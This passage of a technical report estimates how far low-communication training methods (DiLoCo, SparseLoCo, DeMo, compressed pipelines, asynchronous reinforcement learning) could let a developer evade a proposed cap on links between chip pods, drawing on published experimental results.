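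DiLoCo requires every replica to hold the entire model. At about 10 bytes per parameter, and before counting activations, a pod of 16 H100s can hold at most 128 billion parameters, and a pod of 128 H100s can hold about a trillion.

The method also needs extra memory. Besides the parameters and Adam's two running averages, each replica stores the parameters from the last exchange and the outer optimizer's momentum. That makes five sets of numbers instead of three, or 67% more memory. Most of the extra data can stay in the server's ordinary memory, because Streaming DiLoCo needs only one fragment of it on the chips at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues estimate that this adds 20 GB to the 1,117 GB already needed on the chips.

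A pod's size therefore matters as much as its connection speed. If an agreement allowed only pods of 16 H100s, DiLoCo alone could not train a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. An evader would have to move much more of the training state into far slower ordinary memory, or split each replica among several pods and send activations over the capped links.

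## Sending smaller updates: gradient compression

DiLoCo makes replicas exchange updates less often, but each update still holds one number per parameter. Gradient compression makes each update smaller. Most methods discard information, so a high compression ratio is useful only if the model still trains well. Developers usually exchange gradients at 16 or 32 bits per parameter. The ratios below are relative to 16 bits unless otherwise stated.

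### Three ways to shrink a message

Han, Vargaftik and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios*, sort compression methods into three types: quantization, sparsification and low-rank decomposition.

Quantization sends every number in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. Four bits allow 16 values and make the message four times smaller than sending 16-bit numbers. One bit can carry only the sign and makes the message 16 times smaller. Quantization alone can't do much better than that, because every parameter still needs at least one bit.

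Sparsification sends only some of the numbers in an update. In random sparsification, the sender and receiver use a shared seed to generate the same random selection, so the message needs only the values. Sending one number in 64 makes the message 64 times smaller. Top-k sparsification sends the k numbers with the largest absolute values. This is usually a better choice, but the message must also include their positions.

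Two methods for training language models, DeMo and SparseLoCo, limit the bits needed for positions by cutting each parameter matrix into 64-by-64 blocks and choosing k numbers to send from each block. A block has 4,096 positions, so each position takes 12 bits. With k = 64 and 16-bit values, each number sent takes 28 bits, which makes the message 37 times smaller; it would be 64 times smaller if positions took no space. With 2-bit values, positions make up six-sevenths of the message. A more efficient code can shorten them, but for k = 64 no code can average less than 7.36 bits per position.

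Low-rank decomposition approximates the gradient of a parameter matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A gradient with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns has 268 million numbers. If the product of a 16,384 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 16,384 matrix approximates it well, the replica can send those two matrices instead, which have 2.1 million numbers in total. In PowerSGD, the best-known version, all replicas multiply their gradients by the same thin matrix, so they can average the small results directly.

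DeMo also uses a more compact representation, but combines it with top-k. It applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images, which rewrites each block of 4,096 numbers as the strengths of 4,096 wave patterns. The transform loses no information. DeMo then sends only the strongest few patterns, and the receiver reverses the transform. It is surprising that this helps, because model parameters have no natural order like the pixels of a photograph. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, found that random patterns worked marginally better than waves, which suggests that the benefit comes from mixing the numbers in a block and not from any wave-like structure in them.

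| Method | Setting | Bits per parameter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 4 bits per number | 4 | 4× |
| Quantization | signs only | 1 | 16× |
| Random sparsification | 1 number in 64, 16-bit values | 0.25 | 64× |
| Top-k | 1 number in 64, 16-bit values, 12-bit positions | 0.44 | 37× |
| Top-k with quantization | 1 number in 64, 2-bit values, 12-bit positions | 0.22 | 73× |
| Low-rank | rank 64, matrix of 16,384 × 16,384, 16-bit values | 0.125 | 128× |

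### Error feedback

Top-k alone would keep sending the same few parameters and omit the rest. Error feedback corrects this by having the replica store whatever it left out and add it to the next update before choosing again. In the following example, a replica can send only one of four numbers in each round.

| Round | New update | With leftovers added | Sent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 5, −4, 1) | (6, 5, −4, 1) | 6, in position 1 | (0, 5, −4, 1) |
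| 2 | (5, 4, −4, 0) | (5, 9, −8, 1) | 9, in position 2 | (5, 0, −8, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 3, −4, 1) | (10, 3, −12, 2) | −12, in position 3 | (10, 3, 0, 2) |

Without error feedback, the replica would send the first number every time and never send the other three. With it, the 5 omitted in round 1 arrives in round 2 as part of the 9, and the third number's three updates of −4 arrive together in round 3. The updates add up to (16, 12, −12, 2). The replica has sent (6, 9, −12, 0) and still holds the remaining (10, 3, 0, 2), so none of the total is lost.

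The delay does some harm because the replica calculated the old corrections for a model that has since changed. SparseLoCo therefore multiplies the leftovers by 0.95 each round, so very old ones shrink toward zero.

Error feedback probably also explains why studies disagree about how far quantization can go. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found that 2-bit messages raised loss by 32%. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced SparseLoCo in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. They used error feedback and found that 2-bit messages did not reduce quality, though 1-bit messages ruined the model in their tests too.

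Error feedback doesn't work with every compression method. Muon is a newer optimizer that adjusts each parameter matrix as a whole. In *Sign compression for Muon*, Smirnova and Kravatskiy (2026) proved that when replicas reduce Muon's output to signs, error feedback can fail whatever the step size and momentum. In theory, it does work if the replicas compress the gradient before Muon processes it.

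### Compressing the gradient at every step

*CocktailSGD* (2023) reports one of the highest compression ratios quoted for language models. It combines random and top-k sparsification with quantization, and compressed messages up to 117-fold for models with up to 20 billion parameters without hurting convergence. Training over a 500 Mb/s network was only about 1.2 times slower than in a data center.

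These experiments all involved fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model using a relatively small amount of new data. Fine-tuning updates are probably easier to compress, because the model is already good and its parameters don't have to change much. An evader who wants a new frontier model has to pre-train it from scratch, so the 117-fold figure is weak evidence of how much compression an interconnect cap would have to account for.

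DeMo's results are for pre-training. Each replica keeps its own momentum, sends the strongest components at every step, and subtracts some or all of what it sent. What remains stays in the momentum, so error feedback needs no extra memory. Peng and colleagues trained models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With k = 8, the larger model sent 27.6 MB per step, compared with 2,417 MB for ordinary data parallelism with AdamW, an 88-fold reduction. It scored 47% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, while the AdamW model scored 43%.

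DeMo's reduction could have been larger. Choosing 8 numbers out of 4,096 is a 512-fold cut, but the messages work out at 12 bytes per number sent. With a 12-bit position and a 16-bit value, each number would have taken 3.5 bytes, and the reduction would have been about 290-fold.

The quality of models trained with DeMo is more doubtful. Peng and colleagues used a recommended learning rate for AdamW because tuning it over the full length would have cost too much, so their baseline may have been weak. When Sarfi and colleagues trained a model with 512 million parameters, DeMo's loss was 2.83 and AdamW's was 2.69, a gap of about 5%, which is large for this field. But their run was much shorter for its size than Peng and colleagues' runs, at 20 tokens per parameter instead of 85 or more, and DeMo may need longer to catch up.

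### Adding compression to DiLoCo

DiLoCo's replicas exchange pseudo-gradients, which behave differently from gradients when compressed. More of the parameters change by a meaningful amount over many steps, so dropping most of the changes is riskier. The inner optimizer, AdamW, also scales each parameter's steps to a similar size, which probably makes the values easier to round but makes it harder to pick out the largest ones to send.

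The experiments broadly support this. Four-bit quantization has been difficult in ordinary training, and *SDP4Bit* (2024) reports that two earlier methods failed to match the uncompressed loss at that precision. Streaming DiLoCo used 4 bits without visible harm. But when Douillard and colleagues set some pseudo-gradient values to zero instead of rounding them, the model became significantly worse, especially if they picked the values at random. In tests by Sarfi and colleagues, DeMo's cosine transform also helped with gradients, lowering DeMo's loss from 2.87 to 2.83, but not with pseudo-gradients, where it raised SparseLoCo's loss from 2.72 to 2.75.

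Top-k compression, which sends only the largest values in each update, fails on standard DiLoCo even with error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues attribute the failure to the outer momentum. When it builds up from these updates, they argue, a few parameters come to dominate.

SparseLoCo replaces the outer momentum with error feedback, since the leftovers, like momentum, are a running total of past updates. To test this, the team first ran DiLoCo without outer momentum, which raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. They then gave each replica its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries after every exchange, much as error feedback does. The loss was 2.761, almost the same as normal DiLoCo's.

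In the main test, eight replicas trained the 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens and synchronized every 15 steps. SparseLoCo sent about 3% of the values at 2 bits each and reached a loss of 2.70. DiLoCo reached 2.76 with messages 30 times as large. Choosing the same share of values at random gave 2.98, so selecting the values deliberately is worth the extra data needed to send their positions. SparseLoCo also came within 0.1% of AdamW's loss on a small mixture-of-experts model.

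The table compares these results with AdamW synchronizing at every step with 16-bit messages. It counts only what each replica sends.

| Method and share of values sent | Parameters | Smaller messages | H | Total reduction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo, 0.78% | 512 million | 102× | 1 | 102× | +5.2% |
| DiLoCo, 100% at 8 bits | 512 million | 2× | 15 | 30× | +2.6% |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% | 512 million | 59× | 15 | 890× | +0.4% |
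| SparseLoCo, 0.78% | 512 million | 187× | 15 | 2,800× | +3.7% |
| SparseLoCo, 6.25% | 2 billion | 34× | 50 | 1,700× | +0.9% |

According to the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted, a developer needs about 20% more computation to make up for a 0.9% higher loss, and more than twice the computation to make up for a 3.7% higher loss.

The 2-billion-parameter run is the most useful of these results for judging an interconnect cap, because it combines the largest model with 16 replicas and a fairly long interval. SparseLoCo has since been used to train a 72-billion-parameter model, but nobody trained the same model conventionally, so the quality lost to compression at that size is unknown.

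### Do the savings multiply?

If messages are 50 times smaller and replicas send them 50 times less often, traffic falls 2,500-fold. But the SparseLoCo experiments are discouraging about whether the model can tolerate both at once. This table gives the final loss of the 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. AdamW's loss was 2.69.

| Share of values sent | H = 15 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
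| 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
| 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 12.5% | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| 100% (DiLoCo) | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |

As the interval between synchronizations grows, the replicas have to send a larger share of the values to reach the same loss. A developer who would accept a loss of 2.79 could synchronize every 15 steps and send 0.78% of the values, which averages 0.36 MB per training step. Synchronizing every 50 steps would require sending 6.25% to get the same loss, which raises the average to about 0.61 MB per step.

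The smallest share of parameters that still beat DiLoCo was 1.56% at H = 15, 6.25% at H = 50, 12.5% at H = 100 and, in a run with twice as much text, 25% at H = 250. Divided by the number of steps, each share is between 0.10% and 0.13% of the parameters per step. So for this model, waiting longer between updates hardly reduced how many values the replicas had to send per step, although each value's position takes less data to send when the share is larger.

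This test used one small model, and larger models seem to tolerate long intervals between synchronizations better, so the trade-off may be milder for frontier models. But it is the most direct test available, and it suggests that top-k and infrequent synchronization remove much of the same redundancy. Quantization seems easier to combine with either.

Compression also doesn't solve DiLoCo's difficulty with many replicas. With H = 50 and 32 replicas, SparseLoCo's best loss was 2.88. That is lower than DiLoCo's 2.93 but 7% higher than AdamW's, and closing the gap with AdamW would take about four times the computation.

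Other combinations have had mixed results. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) combines DeMo's transform with infrequent synchronization and reports up to 16 times less traffic than DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues added Streaming DiLoCo's fragments to SparseLoCo on a 1-billion-parameter model, which cut the largest burst to a third without changing the loss. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training diverged within about 900 steps when it used Streaming DiLoCo's overlap without its fragments. The parts of these methods depend on one another, so an evader would have to test a new combination before relying on it.

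### Ratios that don't compare like with like

Even leaving quality aside, multiplying published compression ratios can give a wrong result because they use different baselines. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SparseLoCo compressed the pseudo-gradients of a 72-billion-parameter model "more than 146×". SparseLoCo sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per parameter. The compression ratio is 146 against a 32-bit baseline but only 73 against a 16-bit one.

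Han and colleagues criticize this habit. None of the eight compression systems they reviewed had been compared with a 16-bit baseline, although switching from 32-bit to 16-bit messages made one of their test models train 36% faster, with negligible loss of accuracy. On a fast 100 Gb/s network, plain top-k at 8 bits per parameter was slower than sending everything at 16 bits, because choosing and collecting the values took so long. On a very slow link, this overhead would hardly matter. They recommend judging a method by the time it takes to reach a given accuracy, which can't be inferred from its compression ratio.

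Estimates of compression can also leave out the bits needed to record which values were sent. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a developer who had been sending 8-bit numbers could train a model eight times larger by switching to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the values. But identifying that quarter takes at least 0.8 bits per parameter, nearly as much as the values themselves, so the messages would be about 4.4 times smaller, not eight. Epoch AI does warn that many of these techniques are untested at scale or in combination.

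No experiment has combined CocktailSGD's 117-fold reduction in traffic with DiLoCo's 500-fold reduction, so their product, 58,500-fold, is untested. CocktailSGD's figure comes from fine-tuning, and DiLoCo's comes from a model with 150 million parameters. The controlled pre-training tests that kept the loss within 1% of AdamW's reduced traffic 890-fold and 1,700-fold.

### Sending less than you receive

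Those figures apply only to what each replica sends. In ordinary averaging, the message stays the same size however many replicas take part, because they add their numbers together along the way. With top-k, each replica picks different positions, so the combined message grows with the number of replicas. In the 2-billion-parameter test, 16 replicas each sent 6.25% of the values, which together could cover every parameter.

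SparseLoCo's replicas normally collect one another's messages and add them up themselves. Each replica sends 0.48 bits per parameter and receives 15 times as much, about 7 bits. That is only 2.2 times less than receiving a single 16-bit average. Combined with the saving from H = 50, the reduction is about 110-fold.

A pod-level cap would presumably limit both uploads and downloads, so downloads would be the bottleneck. If 16 pods of 128 H100s each split Llama 3.1 405B's training batch, data parallelism would require about 16 GB/s (131 Gb/s) each way per pod. With the settings from the 2-billion-parameter test, each pod would send about 78 Mb/s but receive about 1.2 Gb/s.

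Some methods keep the combined update small. Han and colleagues had replicas first identify which blocks of the gradient were largest overall and then send only those. Every replica therefore sent the same blocks, which kept the sum small. In one version of DeMo, a central server adds up the messages and returns only the sign of each value in the sum, which takes 1 bit per parameter. If SparseLoCo also worked with only the signs returned, which Sarfi and colleagues did not test, each pod in the Llama example would need to receive about 160 Mb/s.

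## Splitting one model across slow links

DiLoCo and gradient compression both assume that each pod can hold a complete copy of the model. If the model is too large, several pods must split it and exchange activations for every token.

### The largest model a pod can train

The 10 bytes per parameter in How To Scale Your Model exclude the gradient and a more precise copy of each parameter. A common arrangement that includes both takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the precise copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages.

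| Chips with 80 GB each | Total memory | Largest model at 10 bytes | Largest model at 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 640 GB | 64 billion parameters | 40 billion parameters |
| 16 | 1,280 GB | 128 billion | 80 billion |
| 128 | 10,240 GB | 1,024 billion | 640 billion |

The real limits are somewhat lower because activations also use memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 81 chips, so it fits in a pod of 128 but not one of 16. DeepSeek-V3 would need 134 chips, though DeepSeek's more compact number formats would bring it under 128.

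A developer can raise these limits by moving the precise copy and Adam's averages to the servers' ordinary memory. Only 4 bytes per parameter then stay on the chips, so eight chips can hold 160 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. The server would need 1.9 TB of ordinary memory, and Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 servers come with 2 TB.

The effect on speed depends on the model. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with its own pipeline on 16 older V100 chips, using four layers of a model. With layers of width 4,096, keeping data in ordinary memory was faster, taking 34 minutes per batch while the pipeline took 44. With layers of width 12,288, the parameters themselves no longer fit on the chip, and keeping data in ordinary memory took 273 minutes while the pipeline took 168. A developer can therefore work around the chips' memory limit,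 but only up to a point.

Another option is to divide the parameters among pods and have each pod fetch the ones it needs. According to *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), developers commonly train very large models this way, but every layer requires all the chips that share it to exchange data. Across a slow link, each pod would have to download most of the model in both the forward and backward passes, even more data than in a gradient exchange. Tensor parallelism is no better, since Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that at 500 Mb/s it becomes practical only for layers more than 65,536 numbers wide, four times the width of Llama 3.1 405B. That leaves pipeline parallelism as the most promising way to split a model between pods.

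### What a pipeline sends between pods

Scher and Thiergart tested their example cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) against a pipeline. They imagine a developer who claims to be running inference on 128 separate pods of 128 H100s but is actually training one enormous model across all of them. They assume a model width of only 5,000, which favors the developer. At 16 bits per number, one token's activations take 80,000 bits, so the link can carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama 3.1's cluster, which had the same number of chips, processed 2.6 million tokens per second, about 2,000 times the compressed rate.

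This example needs two corrections. First, a pod in the middle of a pipeline sends activations to the next pod and gradients to the previous one, so it sends two lists of numbers per token. That halves the rate to 6.25 tokens per second, or 625 with compression. Second, the comparison with Llama exaggerates the slowdown, because the imagined model is 128 times as deep. With the usual 12 × width² parameters per layer, it would have about 4.8 trillion parameters, and the same chips could process only about 226,000 tokens per second even with perfect links. Even with compression, the cap would therefore slow this run by a factor of about 360, which still exceeds Scher and Thiergart's target of 100.

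A general formula shows what matters. Suppose a pod sustains F FLOP per second and holds n of the model's parameters. It can process F/6n tokens per second. If the model has width d and each number takes w bytes, a pod in the middle of the pipeline needs a bandwidth in each direction of

B = 2dw × F/6n = dwF/3n.

A larger pod has more computing power and can hold more parameters, so F and n grow together. At 16 bytes per parameter, an H100 holds 5 billion parameters. If each chip sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second, a full pod processes about 13,300 tokens per second, regardless of how many chips it has. At Llama's width of 16,384, the pod needs 874 MB/s (7 Gb/s) each way. Smaller full pods therefore need links as fast as larger ones do to take part in a pipeline. A partly full pod needs a faster link because it finishes each token sooner.

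That is far less than the 131 GB/s a 128-chip pod needs to exchange gradients at every step of Llama's training, but more than the 0.26 GB/s it needs with DiLoCo and 500 inner steps. Unlike DiLoCo, a pipeline cannot save bandwidth by communicating less often, because the next pod cannot start on a token until it receives that token's activations. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call it an open question whether pipeline or tensor parallelism can achieve savings like DiLoCo's.

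### Why wider models need less bandwidth

Ryabinin and colleagues call the relationship between a model's width and its traffic the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² numbers. If n doubles, the chip does eight times as much arithmetic and sends four times as much data, so it computes for twice as long per number sent.

The measurements used one V100 at each pipeline stage and a 500 Mb/s link in each direction. The table shows the share of time the chips spent computing.

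| Model | Width | No added delay | 100 ms round-trip delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 768 | 18% | 3% |
| Larger BERT-style model | 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| Layers the size of GPT-3's | 12,288 | 82% | 60% |
| Three layers per chip, 8-bit activations | 4,096 | 90% | 72% |

The law helps an evader only while the pod has memory to spare. Once the pod is full, widening the model means fitting fewer layers into each pod. In the formula above, n stays fixed while d grows, so the pod needs more bandwidth. To minimize traffic, an evader with full pods would prefer a narrow, very deep model, like the one in Scher and Thiergart's example. But depth adds delay, because tokens pass through the layers one after another.

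In SWARM, the training system that Ryabinin and colleagues built, several machines hold copies of each pipeline stage. A machine can send its activations to any machine that holds the next stage, so the route is not fixed. Faster machines receive more work. If a machine fails, the others at its stage take over, and every five minutes the system can move a machine from an underused stage to an overloaded one. The machines at each stage average their gradients once they have processed enough text.

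The team trained a model on 400 T4s, small data-center chips, for about four weeks. The loss fell about as it did in an ordinary data-parallel run on 128 A100s. The model had only 1 billion parameters, because 16 layers in each stage shared one set, but it needed as much computation as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters. Sharing also made the gradients smaller. In a separate speed test, the T4s reached 92% of their best possible speed with shared layers but only 46% with ordinary ones.

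The shared-layer model needed about 320 Mb/s for uploads and 400 Mb/s for downloads to keep a T4 fully busy. Scher and Thiergart infer that a cap would probably have to be below hundreds of megabits per second. SWARM is evidence against a cap in the hundreds, but a pipeline would need far more compression than SWARM's 8-bit scheme to work at 1 Mb/s.

### Sending smaller activations

Activations are harder to compress than gradients. When replicas average their gradients, some of the compression errors cancel out. An error in an activation goes straight into the next layer, and later layers can amplify it. Error feedback doesn't help much, since the next message is about a different token and the correction would arrive too late.

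Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, tried to avoid these errors by changing the model so that its activations are easy to compress. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, originally called Protocol Models. It relies on how each layer of a language model adds its output to the activations it received, so the activations at any point are the token's embedding (the list of numbers that initially represents it) plus everything the layers have added. If every layer can add only combinations of the same few patterns, a pod needs to send only the amount of each pattern.

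Suppose a model has width 4 and its layers can add only multiples of (1, 1, −1, 0). A token starts as (2, 0, 1, 3), and after several layers its activations are (5, 3, −2, 3). The layers have added (3, 3, −3, 0), which is 3 times (1, 1, −1, 0). The sending pod transmits the number 3 and the token's identity. The receiving pod looks up the token's starting values in its own copy of the embedding table and adds (3, 3, −3, 0) to recover the activations exactly.

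The actual method updates the patterns slowly during training, about once every 500 steps. It also modifies AdamW so that its updates respect the restriction, and lets part of each embedding change within the same patterns. Gradients travel back in the same compressed form. With a width of 4,096 and 40 patterns, each message is about 100 times smaller. Nothing is lost in transmission, but the restriction gives the model's layers less freedom, which could make the model worse.

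Ramasinghe and colleagues report no such loss. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters over simulated 80 Mb/s links, with one layer on each chip. With compression, it processed 592 tokens per second, compared with 36 without compression and 603 over 100 Gb/s links. After 12 hours, its perplexity on one dataset was 23.01, compared with 23.08 for the model trained over the fast links. But by then it had trained on only about 26 million tokens, whereas a full run for a model of this size would use about 40 billion.

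A 640-million-parameter model gives better evidence on quality because the team trained it on 12 billion tokens, close to the usual 20 per parameter. Its perplexity was 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 chips in four regions, over real connections of 60 to 350 Mb/s. With compression, training was as fast as in a single region with links of at least 16 Gb/s, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

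*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) says that decentralized pipeline training is "now well established", partly thanks to this method. A newer test by another group casts doubt on that. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026), Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky found that Subspace Networks did much worse than uncompressed training, even with far milder compression. They also introduced an alternative, MAPL, in which each boundary between stages learns its own set of patterns. The table shows their results for 1-billion-parameter models. The loss column gives the increase over uncompressed training with four and eight pipeline stages, and the last column gives the average score on four standard tests with four stages.

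| Method | Compression | Increase in loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | none | none | 44.1 |
| Subspace Networks | 8× | 13.9% and 15.1% | 37.6 |
| MAPL | 8× | 1.4% and 2.0% | 43.3 |
| MAPL with vector quantization | 16× | 3.0% and 2.3% | 32.4 |

Under Charles and colleagues' scaling law, making up for a 14 to 15% higher loss would take roughly 15 to 20 times as much computation. Making up for MAPL's higher loss at 8-fold compression would take about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much.

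The last row shows why loss alone is not enough to judge compression. Vector quantization replaces groups of numbers with references to a shared table of typical values. It raised the loss by only 2 to 3%, yet the test score fell almost to 31, the score expected from random guessing. Something went badly wrong in either the compressed model or the way the team tested it.

The two groups' findings on Subspace Networks are hard to reconcile. Janson and colleagues had a competing method to promote, and they kept the shared training settings the same for every method, which may have suited Subspace Networks poorly. Pluralis has a commercial interest in decentralized training. The optimizer does not seem to explain the difference, since Subspace Networks did even worse in the retest when Janson and colleagues used AdamW throughout.

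There is some reason to doubt that activations can be compressed 100-fold without harming the model. In an uncompressed model of width 1,024, Janson and colleagues found that about 250 patterns captured 99% of the variation in the activations after the embeddings were subtracted. That would allow only about fourfold compression with little loss. To compress further, developers have to train the model to work within the restriction, as both methods do. Janson and colleagues also found that different stages learned quite different patterns, which may explain why using one set of patterns for the whole model works less well.

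This disagreement matters a great deal for a cap. The next table applies the formula for a full pod to a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B.

| Compression | Largest model tested | Bandwidth needed each way | Slowdown at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 7 Gb/s | 7,000× |
| 8×, as in MAPL | 1 billion parameters | 870 Mb/s | 870× |
| 100×, as in Subspace Networks | 8 billion parameters | 70 Mb/s | 70× |

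If the 100-fold claim holds for much larger models, the example cap would not slow training by the intended factor of 100. If 8-fold is the practical limit, the cap meets that target by a wide margin.

Pluralis has applied a similar idea to long texts, which developers sometimes split across machines because the activations take up so much memory. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) report cutting the traffic between machines by more than 95%, or more than 20-fold. They trained models with billions of parameters on texts of over 100,000 tokens as quickly over 300 Mb/s links as over 100 Gb/s links. However, 300 Mb/s is still 300 times the example cap.

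### Combining pipelines with infrequent synchronization

One pipeline is usually too slow for a large run. Six pods of 16 H100s could hold Llama 3.1 405B, but even with perfect links, those 96 chips would need about 31 years to repeat its training. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 125 such pipelines, each training a copy of the same model. Each pod would have to exchange activations with its neighbors in the pipeline and pseudo-gradients with the pods that hold the same layers in other pipelines, all over the same capped connection.

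*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu et al., 2025) combines DiLoCo with pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different chips. Splitting the layers this way made it possible to train a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 A800 chips with 40 GB each, while OpenDiLoCo's software ran out of memory on the same model. Each chip takes 125 inner steps, then averages its pseudo-gradient with those of the chips that hold the same layers in other replicas. The chips compress the pseudo-gradients about twofold with a low-rank approximation and send the results at 4 bits per number. They keep training during the exchange and apply the average one round late.

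The team limited the links to 1 Gb/s, but they describe this limit as applying to data parallelism, meaning the exchange of pseudo-gradients. In their illustration of the method, each cluster contains complete pipelines, and only pseudo-gradients travel between clusters. The experiment therefore shows how to train a large model across several clusters that can each hold it, but not that a pipeline works when a slow link separates its stages.

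| Configuration | Loss after 4,000 steps | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without overlap | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 3,728 |

DiLoCoX was 357 times faster than data parallelism, but its loss was 7.7% higher. Qi, Zhu and colleagues call the effect on quality negligible, though a gap of that size is large by the standards of this field. Both losses are also very high for a model of this size, because 4,000 steps is only the beginning of a real run, so we can't infer much about the finished model from this test.

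DiLoCoX's speed is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison is with ordinary data parallelism, which is impractically slow at 1 Gb/s. At 3,728 tokens per second, each chip performed about 15 trillion FLOP per second, or 5% of its theoretical peak, while developers with fast links usually achieve 35 to 40%. DiLoCoX made a very large model fit on the chips, but training it on 20 tokens per parameter at this rate would take 18 years.

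### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation but not memory or synchronization. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters to synchronize as a dense model that uses the same computation. A pod of 128 H100s training it and processing 131,072 tokens between exchanges would need about 2.4 TB/s each way, compared with 131 GB/s for Llama. With DiLoCo and 500 inner steps, the pod would still need 4.7 GB/s. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore among the hardest to train with data parallelism over slow links, although they are the cheapest to train over fast ones.

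Spreading the experts over several pods solves the memory problem but creates much more traffic. From DeepSeek's figures, V3's chips sent about 10 MB over the InfiniBand network for each token, counting all layers and both passes. If eight pods replaced the eight servers that shared each layer's experts, each pod would send about 1.2 MB per token. At 125 KB/s, the eight pods together could process one token every ten seconds. If V3 were split by layers instead, each pod would send only 29 KB per token, about 43 times less, so an evader would keep all of a layer's experts in the same pod where possible.

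Even so, some developers have tried placing experts on different machines connected over the internet. Epoch AI lists two such systems, Learning@home from 2020 and SPES from 2025. Ryabinin, who co-created Learning@home, and colleagues note that Learning@home supports only certain model designs and needs at least 1 Gb/s, a thousand times the example cap.

An evader could avoid most of this traffic by training the experts separately. DeepSeek already limited each token to experts in four of eight servers. If each token used experts in only one pod, and the same pod at every layer, no activations would have to leave the pod. The pods would need to synchronize only the parameters they all share. In V3, these are about 17 billion of the 671 billion parameters, so synchronization traffic would fall by a factor of about 39. Dividing the experts among eight pods would also reduce memory needs, since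 each pod would hold about 99 billion parameters, which takes 20 H100s instead of 134.

If trained separately, the experts could no longer be combined freely. The developer would have to sort the training text among the pods in advance, and each pod's experts would learn only from that pod's share. Several pods might have to learn the same general knowledge, and a token that needed experts from two pods could not use both. Separate training could let a developer train a very large number of parameters despite a strict cap, but the resulting model might be little better than a collection of smaller ones.

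## Reinforcement learning and other training that consists mostly of running the model

Low-communication pre-training methods have to move gradients, pseudo-gradients or activations across the capped link. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips run the model and send back only text, which a pod-level cap is designed to allow.

### The training loop

Developers use reinforcement learning after pre-training, mainly to improve a model at tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and coding. Each round has four steps:

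1. Generating chips use the model to write several attempts at each problem.
2. A program scores the attempts, for example by running tests on code.
3. Training chips update the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The training chips send the new parameters to the generating chips.

A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The update makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to that difference. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from the problem.

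The first step, generating attempts, is ordinary inference, and scoring them mostly needs ordinary processors. The training chips exchange gradients, but if the model fits in one pod, the gradients never leave it, so the cap doesn't affect them. The attempts reach the training chips as text, which fits within the 1 Mb/s in Scher and Thiergart's example. Only the last step, delivering new parameters, needs much more bandwidth.

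### Training on attempts from an older model

In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generating chips keep writing attempts with the old parameters instead of sitting idle while a slow link delivers new ones. The training chips therefore learn from attempts by a model that is a few updates old. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that it learned as well with a delay of up to four rounds as with none.

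The Prime Intellect team then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2. One trusted cluster did the training, while volunteers' machines around the world generated attempts at problems. Epoch AI puts the number of machines at more than 800. In each round, the machines generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, and the training cluster used these for eight parameter updates. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the text from one round would take up less than 100 MB, whereas the model's parameters took up 62 GB.

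The training cluster sent the parameters in pieces to relay servers, and the volunteers' machines started downloading before the last pieces had arrived. Delivery took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. In the main run, the volunteers' machines needed 29 minutes after a delivery to produce enough checked attempts for a round, and the training cluster needed 21 minutes to process a round. Because these stages overlapped, the training chips were rarely idle.

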